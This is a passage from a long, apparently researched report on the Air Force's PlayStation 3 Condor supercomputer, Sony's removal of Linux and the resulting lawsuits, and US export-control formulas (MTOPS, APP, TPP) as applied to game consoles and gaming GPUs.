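The team calculated that an image of an area five kilometres across would take 1,664 consoles, or 97% of Condor. Each would receive 32 megabytes of data every 20.8 seconds, or 12 million bits a second, about 2% of the speed the Tennessee researchers had measured on a console's network port. The console did more than 90,000 operations for each number it received. In the Tennessee tests, about 8,000 would have been enough to keep all six vector cores busy, so the slow network hardly mattered here.

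Linderman's slides, however, describe a laboratory demonstration in May 2008 in which 96 consoles processed an area of the same width. Each console covered about 0.15 square kilometres in that demonstration and about 0.13 in the later test. At the later rate, some 200 consoles would cover a five-kilometre square once. The other 1,400 or so probably worked in staggered sets of 200, each processing a different stretch of radar data. Eight sets could produce a new picture about every two and a half seconds, and each picture would be at least 20 seconds old when it appeared.

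Barnell gave a more ambitious description in public, telling a local newspaper that Condor would allow real-time surveillance of an area about 15 miles wide, according to Griffiss Business Park. That is 23 times the area that needed 1,664 consoles. Even with its GPUs, Condor could have covered it only with coarser or less frequent pictures.

The laboratory also sharpened images of objects in space. Barnell showed the newspaper a picture of a space shuttle in orbit. Before processing, the shuttle was a blurry black triangle. Afterwards, its open cargo bay doors were clearly visible.

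### Reading damaged text

The other main project was a program that read pages with some letters scratched or missing. The laboratory called this neuromorphic computing because the program loosely imitated the brain. The program divided the work between consoles and servers according to what each could hold in memory.

A server cut the image of a page into single characters and sent them to its 22 consoles. Each vector core ran a small neural network called a brain-state-in-a-box, which stores the shapes of known characters in a grid of numbers. Repeatedly multiplying a damaged character by this grid moves it towards the stored shape it most resembles. If a character was too damaged to identify, the server had to work out the word from context.

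In one of Linderman's examples, the consoles could read only "b??i??in?". The server listed matching words, including "besieging", "believing" and "beginning", and chose "beginning" because it fitted the rest of the sentence best. The data for finding words took up more than 200 megabytes, which would have nearly filled a console's memory, whereas the server's processor cores could share a single copy.

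The character network ran at 108 gigaFLOPS per console, or 70% of peak. It reached that speed because its grid fit in the vector core's own memory, so the core did not have to wait for main memory.

Condor could read 16 to 20 pages a second, according to Barnell and colleagues. Barnell told Graham that it recovered about 99.9% of words and sentences even with 20 to 30% of the characters missing. The technical paper reports only speed, so it does not confirm the accuracy figure.

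More damage to a page did not slow the consoles, which did the same work on every character. But the servers took longer because they had more possible words to consider, and the two stages increasingly had to wait for each other. Running both stages at once with larger buffers between them cut the time, by as much as half when the stages took about equally long. On badly damaged pages the servers were the bottleneck, so extra consoles would not have made the program faster.

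### Putting the consoles to sleep

Condor used 256 kilowatts when everything was running, and the consoles accounted for two-thirds of that. A PlayStation 3 drew 95 watts when idle but only 5 in sleep mode, so putting all 1,716 consoles to sleep saved about 154 kilowatts. The laboratory set up the consoles so that a network signal could wake them, and users reserved the groups they needed through a web page.

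Barnell and colleagues wrote that a typical supercomputer keeps all its nodes on and uses up to 70% of its peak power even when they are idle. Condor averaged about 40% of its peak power during the working week and 18% at weekends. They estimated that this saved $219,964 a year. The power figures imply a saving of about 814,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which works out at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a high price for electricity alone, so it probably includes the cost of cooling.

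The savings were large partly because the machine was often idle. In July 2011, the busiest month Barnell lists, users took up 7% of the available computing hours on the servers and GPUs. His figures do not cover the consoles. Low use was partly deliberate, as the laboratory wanted researchers to get immediate access instead of waiting in a queue. But idle time also raises the cost of each hour of useful work.

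### Was Condor ten times cheaper?

The Air Force's claims about how much Condor saved varied. Littell quotes Barnell as saying that it cost 10 to 20 times less than equivalent computing power. Time's *The Ultimate War Game* similarly puts its cost at 5 to 10% of the cost of a system developed by the military. Three weeks after the announcement, Barnell told Graham that the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, which would be 25 to 40 times as much as Condor.

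The highest figures probably come from machines like Roadrunner, which IBM built at Los Alamos with an improved version of the Cell. It cost $121 million, according to Physics Today's *World’s first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (2013), and in 2008 it became the first computer to sustain 1,000 teraFLOPS on Linpack. At that rate, a machine half as fast would cost about $60 million. But Roadrunner sustained that speed in double precision, where Condor's peak was only about 98 teraFLOPS. Even if Condor had sustained its peak, it would have cost $20 per gigaFLOPS, compared with $121 for Roadrunner, so its advantage was at most six times. Roadrunner was also two years older and had a much faster network.

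A tenfold saving is accurate for the purchase request's comparison of a Cell processor in a console with one in a server. For radar imaging, the laboratory's measurements support a four- or fivefold saving over ordinary servers. They do not include the GPUs, which may have been the strongest competitor. Linderman's slides show eight Tesla cards handling an area nine kilometres across, but from 500 pulses a second instead of 7,500, so the results are hard to compare.

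The claims also leave out the cost of programming. The laboratory spent 12 staff-weeks on its first PlayStation 3 program, the character network. At $5,000 a week, that is $60,000, or 3% of Condor's budget. This is modest for a program that runs on hundreds of consoles for years, but a computing centre with a hundred programs would have to pay it again for many of them.

Linderman also reported that the team had made its radar program more than 300 times as fast as the original Xeon version. Since a well-written program ran faster on a Xeon server than on a console, most of that gain must have come from better programming or from using many consoles at once. Comparing a carefully tuned console program with an old server program would therefore exaggerate the console's advantage. The 2013 paper avoided this problem by comparing tuned programs on both machines.

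Programmers also had to work around two faults. The Cell's vector cores always rounded single-precision numbers towards zero, so errors built up in one direction. In a test that added up a million products, their answers were accurate to fewer than 10 binary digits (about three decimal digits), compared with 19 (nearly six decimal digits) for a Xeon using single precision. The consoles also froze occasionally under heavy network and disk traffic, so programs had to save partial results and detect stopped consoles so that other machines could take over their work.

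Housing the consoles could cost more than buying them. Gaurav Khanna, the black hole researcher in Massachusetts, later needed space for 400. According to *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, renovating a laboratory to provide the power and cooling would have cost more than $500,000. That is over $1,250 per console, three times what the Air Force had paid for each one. He put them in a refrigerated shipping container for $30,000 instead. The Air Force laboratory already had a computing facility, and its $2 million figure probably does not include the building.

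Barnell described Condor's capabilities more cautiously than its savings. He told Graham that the laboratory had chosen the hardware to suit particular applications, and that the largest supercomputers were more general-purpose and ran programs that Condor might not.

### Retirement and replacement

Barnell predicted in 2011 that Condor would "fade away" in a couple of years. It lasted between two and five years, but accounts differ on when it closed. According to *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, the Air Force decided to reuse the floor space by late 2012 and offered all the consoles to Khanna, who had become Condor's most active user and took 400. The Verge wrote in December 2019 that the programme had ended about four years earlier, or around 2015. Both may be right if the laboratory gave up the machine in stages. Khanna's slides from September 2014, on a University of Rhode Island page,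 list four full Condor racks that the laboratory had already transferred to his university.

The Air Force sold many of the other consoles as surplus. Several hundred went to the makers of the television series *Person of Interest*, who used them in the first episode of its fifth season to depict a supercomputer made of PlayStation 3s.

Sony's removal of Linux support in 2010 made replacements hard to obtain, but GPUs would probably have displaced the consoles anyway. In 2011 Barnell was already considering 200 of Nvidia's forthcoming Kepler cards for about $400,000. The first Kepler cards for scientific computing had a single-precision peak of about 3.5 teraFLOPS each. Two hundred would have had a combined peak of about 700 teraFLOPS, more than all of Condor, for less than the consoles had cost.

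The laboratory's next system with the Condor name, Agile Condor, was a much smaller computer in a pod that a drone could carry under its wing to process radar data during flight. Barnell and Raymond (2015), in *Agile Condor*, describe a design with mobile GPUs that would deliver 5 to 10 teraFLOPS from 400 to 500 watts, at least six times as much computing per watt as the console cluster. The laboratory flew it in 2017 and 2018, according to *High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor®* (2018). The project continued the work that the team had begun in 2007 with eight consoles on an aircraft.

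The Defense Department programme that paid for Condor has gone back to conventional suppliers for large computers on the ground. DoD HPCMP's *Centers News* announces new systems totalling 13 petaFLOPS (13,000 teraFLOPS) for the Air Force laboratory's centre in Ohio. They use Nvidia's H100, a GPU made for data centres.

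## Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3

Sony left OtherOS, the feature that let owners install Linux, out of new PlayStation 3s in 2009, and in 2010 it released a software update that removed the feature from older ones. When the Air Force brought Condor into service in November 2010, Sony had stopped making consoles that could join it about 14 months earlier. Both changes were commercial decisions. Neither Sony's announcement nor the orders in the lawsuits that followed mention a request from any government, and the US government was one of the customers the changes hurt.

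### From the slim model to firmware 3.21

In September 2009 Sony replaced the original PlayStation 3 with a slimmer model that could not run Linux. Sony assured owners of the older model that they would still be able to run Linux, according to *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2011).

In January 2010 George Hotz, a hacker known for his work on the iPhone, used Linux to get past some of the console's protections. In late February Sony still said that Linux would stay on older consoles, according to Linux Magazine's *Sony Removes Linux from PlayStation 3*. In March it announced that firmware 3.21, a new version of the console's built-in software, would disable OtherOS from 1 April.

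Sony gave "security concerns" as its reason in *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update*. It said the change would help owners keep their access to games and other entertainment "on a more secure system", but did not describe the threat. Hotz's work is the most likely explanation. Sony had repeated its promise about a month after Hotz published his work, so the company may have taken time to decide how serious the problem was.

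### Security or money?

Critics doubted that Linux put Sony's games at risk. Linux Magazine pointed out that Hotz had not broken the encryption that stopped people from copying the games. A commenter on Sony's blog complained that the company had removed a whole feature when it could have repaired the weakness.

Owners who sued Sony alleged that it was really trying to save money. The savings could have come from no longer maintaining OtherOS, since Sony would have had to keep testing the feature and fixing any weaknesses people found through it. Readers of the technology site Techdirt suggested that Sony wanted to be rid of customers who bought consoles below cost and never bought a game.

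The second theory is weak, and security explains the timing better. Other Techdirt readers replied that Sony's manufacturing cost had fallen to about $240 by July 2009 and that it no longer lost money on the console. One commenter on Sony's blog put the loss at about $250 per console, but even at that rate Sony would have lost only about $500,000 on the 2,036 consoles the Air Force laboratory had bought. Sony had sold some 10 million of the original model in the United States. The slim model had already stopped laboratories from buying new consoles for Linux, and an update could not recover money lost on old ones.

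### The choice Sony gave owners

Owners could refuse firmware 3.21 and keep Linux, but they could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, which they needed for online play and chat. They also could not play new games or Blu-ray films that required version 3.21 or later. Owners who accepted the update lost access to any files stored in the Linux part of the hard disk, so Sony told them to back up those files first.

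In *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*, Milian (2010) wrote that owners needed the update only to compete online. Sony listed more features that required it. Owners who refused the update were unable to play a growing number of games that needed the new firmware, but those who used the console only as a Linux computer lost nothing.

Some owners had bought the console both to play games and to run Linux. Commenters on Sony's blog reported that Amazon had refunded £84, about a fifth of the price, to a European customer and let him keep the console. He had cited a European Union law that requires goods to match the seller's description. The law holds the retailer responsible, so he complained to Amazon rather than Sony.

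### The Air Force's replacement problem

The Air Force's consoles kept running because firmware 3.21 could remove OtherOS only if someone installed the update. The laboratory had no reason to install it. Its consoles were not used for games and did not connect to Sony's network, according to Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support*.

The laboratory told the news site Ars Technica that it would keep using the consoles it had, but that the change would "make it difficult to replace systems that break or fail". It added that consoles it sent to Sony for repair came back with firmware that did not allow OtherOS, "which seems wrong". Owners could refuse the update only as long as they did not need Sony to repair their console. Engadget's *Air Force feels afterburned as Sony clips the PS3's Linux wings* (2010) noted that hardware is especially likely to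 fail when so many machines are packed together.

The laboratory could not simply buy replacements either, because new consoles were all slim models. In *US Air Force To Suffer From PS3 Update*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, tlhIngan pointed out that most gamers had probably updated their consoles, which made second-hand ones useless too.

The Air Force opened Condor seven months after the update, using consoles it had ordered in January, so the danger was less immediate than some reports made it sound. Milian wrote that the change could eventually mean "game over" for the Air Force's $663,000 contract, and HotHardware wrote in its headline that Sony had nuked PlayStation 3 supercomputing.

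### The lawsuits

Anthony Ventura, a PlayStation 3 owner in California, sued Sony on 27 April 2010, less than four weeks after the update. Other owners filed six more suits by mid-June, and the federal court in northern California combined all seven.

Sony argued that buyers received only a licence to use the console's software and that this licence allowed Sony to disable features, according to Game Developer. Its lawyers also argued that owners had been free to accept or reject the update, The Register (2011) reported.

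Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed all but one of the claims in February 2011 and the last, for computer fraud, that December. He reasoned that Sony had set a new condition for using its online service, which it had no duty to keep running, and had not taken Linux away from anyone. He quoted the Air Force laboratory's complaint, which the owners had included in their case, as evidence against them. The laboratory was still using its consoles and objected only that it could not get more like them, and a manufacturer does not generally wrong its earlier customers when it stops selling a product.

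That reasoning applies better to the Air Force than to people who played games. Seeborg compared the PlayStation Network to a private driving park that Toyota might open to its customers, then close to hybrid cars unless their owners let Toyota disable the battery. The comparison leaves out new games and films that people bought on disc, which could also require the update.

In January 2014, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived the claims of false advertising and unfair competition in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*. Buyers said they had paid extra for a console that Sony advertised as offering both Linux and online play, and the court found this sufficient at that stage. It upheld the dismissal of the warranty claims, noting Sony's warning that updates "may cause some loss of functionality", and of the computer fraud claim, because owners had installed the update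 voluntarily.

#### From $55 to $10.07

The two sides reached a first settlement in 2016. Sony would pay $55 to anyone who could prove they had used Linux on the console, and $9 to other buyers who swore that they had wanted the feature or suffered from its removal. Only about 11,300 people filed claims. Paying them all would have cost Sony about $210,000, according to the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Renewed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2017), while the lawyers had asked for roughly $2.5 million.

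Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had taken over the case, rejected the settlement in January 2017. In her ruling, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2017), she called the number of claims "quite low" and criticised the proof that Sony demanded. The claims administrator had turned down a quarter of the claims from people who said they had used Linux. Many had offered only a sworn statement, or documents about a version of Linux that was free to download and so came without a receipt.

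Under a second settlement, Sony agreed to put $3.75 million into a fund that would pay up to $65 per person. Claimants no longer had to prove that they had used Linux. Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 8 June 2018 in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). She awarded the lawyers $1.25 million and each of the five named plaintiffs $3,500. The lawyers had expected to spend $300,000 to $400,000 on notifying owners and related costs, which would have left about $2.1 million for the other claimants.

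Claimants received much less than $65. Cheques for $10.07 arrived in late 2018, according to GameTyrant's *Other OS Settlement Checks Have Arrived*. A commenter on Tassin (2017) reported receiving the same amount, then another $3.02 from uncollected payments. At $10.07 each, $2.1 million would have paid about 210,000 people, nearly 20 times as many as had claimed under the first settlement. Most of them had probably never installed Linux.

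The settlement covered only people who had bought their consoles for personal, family or household use, so universities and the Air Force received nothing. Sony admitted no wrongdoing. The case never went to trial, so no court made a final ruling on whether Sony was entitled to remove the feature.

### How far Sony's control reached

The slim model affected clusters more directly than the update did, because it ended the supply of new consoles that could run Linux. Without firmware 3.21, however, laboratories could have kept buying used original models for years.

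The update made consoles that could still run Linux hard to find. Sony's lawyers told the court that about 40,000 people had not installed it, though they offered no evidence. If all 40,000 were American owners, about one in 250 of the original consoles sold in the United States could still run Linux. A laboratory trying to build a second Condor would have had to buy 4% of these 40,000 consoles, often from people who had refused the update because they wanted to keep Linux. The true number was probably higher, since Sony would have struggled to count consoles that never went online, including those in clusters.

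Buyers who had stocked up on consoles before Sony removed Linux could keep their clusters running for years. The Air Force laboratory used 1,716 of its 2,036 consoles in Condor, which left up to 320 spares. If 5% of Condor's consoles had failed each year, the laboratory would have needed about 86 replacements annually, and the spares would have lasted nearly four years, perhaps as long as Condor itself. Even without spares, about 1,400 consoles would still have been working after four years at that failure rate. A radar or password program that gives each console its own share of the work would still have run on them, though more slowly.

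Owners could also pass on working consoles without Sony's involvement, as the Air Force did when it gave 400 from Condor to Gaurav Khanna, the black hole researcher.

A foreign weapons laboratory that had bought its consoles before September 2009 would have been in much the same position as the Air Force. It would have had good reason to buy spares from the start, because it could not safely have sent broken consoles to Sony in any case. A laboratory that began in the summer of 2010 would have struggled to find enough consoles for any purpose. Firmware 3.21 applied to all owners alike, whereas export licensing can distinguish allies from adversaries. Sony did choose its customer, however, when it sold original consoles to the Air Force months after introducing the slim model.

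## How US export formulas scored consumer machines, 1999 to 2006

American export rules treated a game console like any other computer. The exporter calculated a speed score for each model and needed a licence if the score exceeded the limit for the destination. Until 2006 the score was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Consumer machines kept crossing the limits because ordinary processors improved faster than the government revised its rules. The best-known case was an Apple desktop computer.

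### Apple's "personal supercomputer"

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. Steve Jobs announced that the US government classified it as a supercomputer and barred Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. A television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer and called Intel Pentium PCs "harmless". That October, Apple left the G4 out of a launch event in Hong Kong. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) blamed the export rules and listed China, Vietnam, Pakistan and the Middle East among the restricted destinations.

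The 450 MHz G4 was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. The licence threshold for civilian buyers in the restricted countries was at least 7,000 MTOPS, so they should have been able to receive the G4 without a licence. But Congress had passed a separate law in 1997, which *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including Russia and China. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. American officials also had to check on the computer after delivery.

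A manufacturer could follow that procedure for a million-dollar machine going to a known laboratory, but hardly for a desktop computer sold in shops. The word "ban" therefore fairly described the commercial effect, though not the law. Asiaweek reported Apple's argument that the restriction should not apply because the G4 was not intended for military or weapons use. The duty to notify, however, also covered civilian sales.

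In July 1999, a month before the launch, the Clinton administration had already told Congress that it would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, which would end the restriction, but the law imposed a six-month wait. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives the new level as 6.5 gigaFLOPS, which confuses two units. TechJunkie points out that the government never classified the G4 as a weapon. The law covered any product that could contribute significantly to a country's military potential.

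The difference between MTOPS and FLOPS explains why the G4 scored so highly. The MTOPS formula gave full credit for an operation on 64-bit numbers and two-thirds credit for one on 32-bit numbers. The G4 had a vector unit, designed largely for images, sound and video, that could do eight 32-bit operations per clock cycle. At 450 MHz, it could do 3.6 billion a second, which counted as 2,400 MTOPS, most of the computer's official rating. The G4 could do only about 0.9 billion 64-bit operations a second.

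McLoughlin and Fergusson also repeat a popular anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The G4's rating was nearly three times as high. But the MTOPS formula ignored memory speed, and a Cray could move data from memory to its processor much faster than a desktop computer could.

### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

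In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the figure to 1,500. From 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers a country belonged to. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, had no limit. Tier 2 included South America and South Korea, while Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East. The limits for these two tiers, in MTOPS, rose as follows:

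| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | merged with Tier 1 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000, when the government abolished the distinction.

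The 6 MTOPS limit that Krebs cited for Iraq applied to all Tier 4 countries: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. That is roughly the performance of Intel's 386, a processor from the mid-1980s.

Two-thirds of the PlayStation 2's 6.2 billion single-precision operations a second comes to about 4,100 MTOPS. In December 2000 that was nearly 700 times the limit for Iraq but only a seventh of the Tier 3 limit of 28,000, which applied to China. Under a version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, from about 2001, computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS, including the PlayStation 2, needed no licence for any country outside Tier 4.

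The government based its limits on what it expected the computer industry to sell. In August 2000 it predicted that computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early the next year, so it set the Tier 3 limit at 28,000, according to GAO. It set the 2002 limit at 190,000 to match a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, wrongly predicting that such servers would be widely available. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found that only Unisys had one, IT World Canada reported.

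GAO's more basic objection was that nobody had worked out what other countries could do with the extra speed. The law required the president to address every military use of computers up to each new limit. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's 1998 study listed 172 such uses up to the August 2000 limit, but the president's report on that increase covered 22. By 1998, the three researchers had also asked the government which countries could use fast computers productively, and had received few answers.

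McLoughlin and Fergusson list some military uses of computers and the speeds of the machines involved. Simulations of nuclear blasts ran on machines of about 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, three-dimensional nuclear weapons simulations on machines of 46,000 to 76,000, and signal processing for towed sonar arrays on machines above 120,000. By 2002 the export limit for China and Russia was higher than all of these. The figures are only a rough guide, because they show which computers researchers happened to use, and slower ones might have been enough.

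### The government's answer to clusters

In December 2000 GAO concluded that clusters had made controls on individual machines ineffective. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had warned in 1995 that clustering would inevitably weaken the controls. GAO's report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had put on its list of suspect buyers, advertised a design for linking workstations with commercially available network equipment.

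The president's reports of 2000 acknowledged that foreign buyers could build clusters but did not mention that the clusters could exceed the new limits. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts. The Energy Department agreed, but Commerce and Defense replied that the government was already studying the matter. GAO asked them for documents about this work and received none.

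GAO collected 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system, and most did nothing about clusters:

- Counting a computer's processors would be simple, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was.
- A standard speed test such as Linpack would give different results on different operating systems, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways around it.
- Officials could attach a monitoring device to each exported computer, but its owner could tamper with the device, and it could not show what the computer was being used for.

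One proposal did address clusters, by raising the limit to the speed they could already reach, between 50,000 and 70,000 MTOPS. A month later, the government went further and raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000. President Clinton said at the time that he favoured ending computer export controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that requirement.

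GAO's website lists a recommendation from the report as "Closed – Implemented". The Defense and Energy Departments carried out a review in 2004 that included performance tests of different computers. They concluded that the government could still control one class of machine, expensive computers with specially designed processors or networks. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a formula aimed at this class, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously.

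### How APP works

The new formula, adjusted peak performance or APP, replaced MTOPS in American rules on 24 April 2006. The official notice, Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), explains the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through examples. For a computer with *n* processors,

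APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ.

*R* is a processor's peak speed, its clock frequency multiplied by the number of additions and multiplications it can do per cycle. Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an *R* of zero. Each core of a chip counts as a separate processor.

The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, reflecting how much of its peak speed each type tended to reach on real programs. To count as a vector processor, a processor must have at least eight registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on), and each must hold at least 64 numbers. This definition fits a traditional Cray but excludes the vector units in consumer chips, whose registers hold only a few numbers.

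The formula gives a result in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. A computer with ordinary processors reached that limit at a peak of 2.5 teraFLOPS, and one with vector processors reached it at 0.83 teraFLOPS.

According to the notice, the multimedia circuits in cheap processors were a main reason for counting only 64-bit operations. MTOPS included these circuits' operations on shorter numbers, which overstated a computer's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. The Power Mac G4, for example, performs 0.9 billion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of 0.00027 WT, so almost 2,800 of them would add up to the new limit.

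APP also greatly relaxed the rules. The 2002 limit had allowed a server with 32 Itanium processors. Under APP, a manufacturer could put 390 of the faster Itanium 2 processors in one machine before it exceeded 0.75 WT.

### The score of a PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 seven months after the United States adopted APP. Neither the notice nor the guide uses a console as an example, but the guide's rules are clear enough to calculate the PlayStation 3's score.

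The guide leaves out processors that are hidden from the programmer, so only six of the Cell's eight vector cores count. Their combined double-precision peak is 10.97 gigaFLOPS. Despite their name, these cores are not vector processors under the rule, because each register holds only two 64-bit numbers. The weight is therefore 0.3:

0.3 × 10.97 gigaFLOPS = 3.3 gigaFLOPS, or 0.0033 WT.

The usual figure of 11 gigaFLOPS for the console leaves out the Cell's general-purpose core, which can do two double-precision operations per cycle, or 6.4 gigaFLOPS. APP counts every processor, so the complete score is

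0.3 × (10.97 + 6.4) gigaFLOPS = 5.2 gigaFLOPS, or 0.0052 WT.

The console's graphics chip adds nothing to its score because the chip has no 64-bit arithmetic. If the scores of individual consoles were simply added together, it would take 144 consoles to reach 0.75 WT, or 228 if only the vector cores counted.

#### Why a thousand consoles score no more than one

Under the rule, exporters add processors' scores together only if the processors share memory or specially designed hardware connects them. A console cluster linked by an ordinary network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, does not qualify, so it gets the score of its fastest node.

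Two of the guide's examples, which use the same AMD Opteron processor at the same speed, show how much this matters. A cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet scores 0.00624 WT, however many servers it has. Cray's XT3, which connects 4,096 of these processors through a network Cray designed, scores 6.39 WT. An Ethernet cluster with the same number of processors scores about a thousandth as much.

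Faster communication cannot explain a gap that large, since Lawrence Livermore had found that clusters could perform about a third as well as the best parallel computers. The rule makes more sense as a judgment about what the government could control. According to the notice, the 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters built from widely available parts that had appeared on the TOP500 list. The government responded to the objection about clusters by no longer trying to control them through this formula.

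The 1,716 consoles in the Air Force's Condor Cluster would have scored about 9 WT, 12 times the 2006 limit, if exporters had been required to add up their scores. Under the actual rule, the score depended on Condor's fastest node, a server with two graphics cards. Such a server had a double-precision peak of about 1 teraFLOPS, which gives at most 0.3 WT. Under this formula, a company could therefore have exported a copy of this Defense Department supercomputer without exceeding the 2006 limit.

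#### Where consoles fell on the control list

A PlayStation 3 was too slow for the list's main computer entry. A lower entry, 4A994, controlled computers for anti-terrorism reasons and began at 0.00001 WT, the new equivalent of 6 MTOPS. The console scored about 500 times that, so by performance alone it belonged in 4A994, and an exporter needed a licence for North Korea, Syria and a few other countries but not for China or Russia. Encryption could put a console in a different entry, since the list required exporters to check computers with encryption functions against a separate chapter.

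Later consoles would also have stayed below the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT. Sony rated the graphics chip of the PlayStation 5, launched in 2020, at 10.3 teraFLOPS in single precision. Chips of that family run double precision at a sixteenth of the speed, so the graphics chip scores about 0.19 WT. The main processor adds at most 0.13 WT. The total is less than half the 2006 limit, which the government has since raised.

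### What a 64-bit formula misses

Five years after Japan required an export licence for the PlayStation 2, it helped propose a formula under which the console scores zero, because its processor has no hardware for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The 4,000 consoles that Iraq was said to have bought would also score zero, even on a network that required exporters to add their scores together.

The switch from MTOPS to APP mattered even more for the PlayStation 3. Its 153.6 billion single-precision operations a second, at two-thirds credit each, would have counted as roughly 102,000 MTOPS. That was more than the Tier 3 limit of 2001 and over half the final limit of 190,000. If MTOPS had stayed in use, a console twice as fast would have needed a licence for export to China. Under APP, the PlayStation 3 reached 0.7% of the limit.

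The lower score is more realistic for nuclear simulations and other work that needs double precision. But the console clusters did much of their most useful work, such as the Air Force's radar images and the codebreaking in Lausanne, in single precision or whole numbers, which APP does not count. A machine built only for codebreaking could score zero however large it was, although codebreaking was one of the government's reasons for controlling computers.

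The formula also gives no credit to other chips for low-precision operations. A processor that did a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, but no 64-bit ones, would also score zero. To control such chips, the United States has since 2023 used another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which counts low-precision operations.

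## US export rules for gaming GPUs since 2022

Since November 2023 the United States has controlled exports of Nvidia's fastest gaming graphics cards to China and several dozen other countries. Each card contains a graphics processing unit (GPU), which draws a game's pictures but can also train and run artificial intelligence models. The first card affected was the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming model. Nvidia has since made slower versions for China whose performance falls just under the export limit.

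### The 2022 rule and fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800, and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory.

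Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a game usually runs on one card and doesn't need fast links to other chips. Fast links were therefore a reasonable sign that a chip was meant for training AI. Nvidia's A100, a GPU for data centres, had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia put the RTX 4090 on sale five days after BIS issued the rule. The card's speed score was 5,285, higher than the A100's 4,992. But it exchanges data with the rest of a PC through a standard slot at only about 64 gigabytes a second, so exporters could send it to China without a licence.

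Nvidia also designed around the link condition by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule dropped the link condition but kept the performance threshold of 4,800. The RTX 4090, which had not changed, therefore came under control on 17 November 2023.

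### How TPP works

The 2023 rule calls the speed score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula multiplies by two because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip has several kinds of processing unit, the exporter adds up their scores.

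The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores, circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Each can do 256 multiply-accumulate operations on 8-bit numbers per clock tick, and Nvidia advertises 2.52 billion ticks a second. That makes 330.3 trillion operations a second, so

TPP = 2 × 330.3 × 8 = 5,285.

The card processes 16-bit numbers half as fast, but they are twice as long, so the score is the same. If a chip's speed varies with precision in some other way, its highest score counts. Neither kind of arithmetic counts towards APP, the older formula for computers.

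A chip's advertised speed can be higher than the speed counted under the export rule. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, which replaced the RTX 4090 in 2025, at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That figure assumes that half the numbers in certain grids are zeros, which the chip can skip. The rule counts only "dense" arithmetic, in which no zeros are skipped, so the exporter must halve the figure to 1,676 trillion. Nvidia already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the TPP is 1,676 times the bit length of 4, or 6,704.

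#### Performance density

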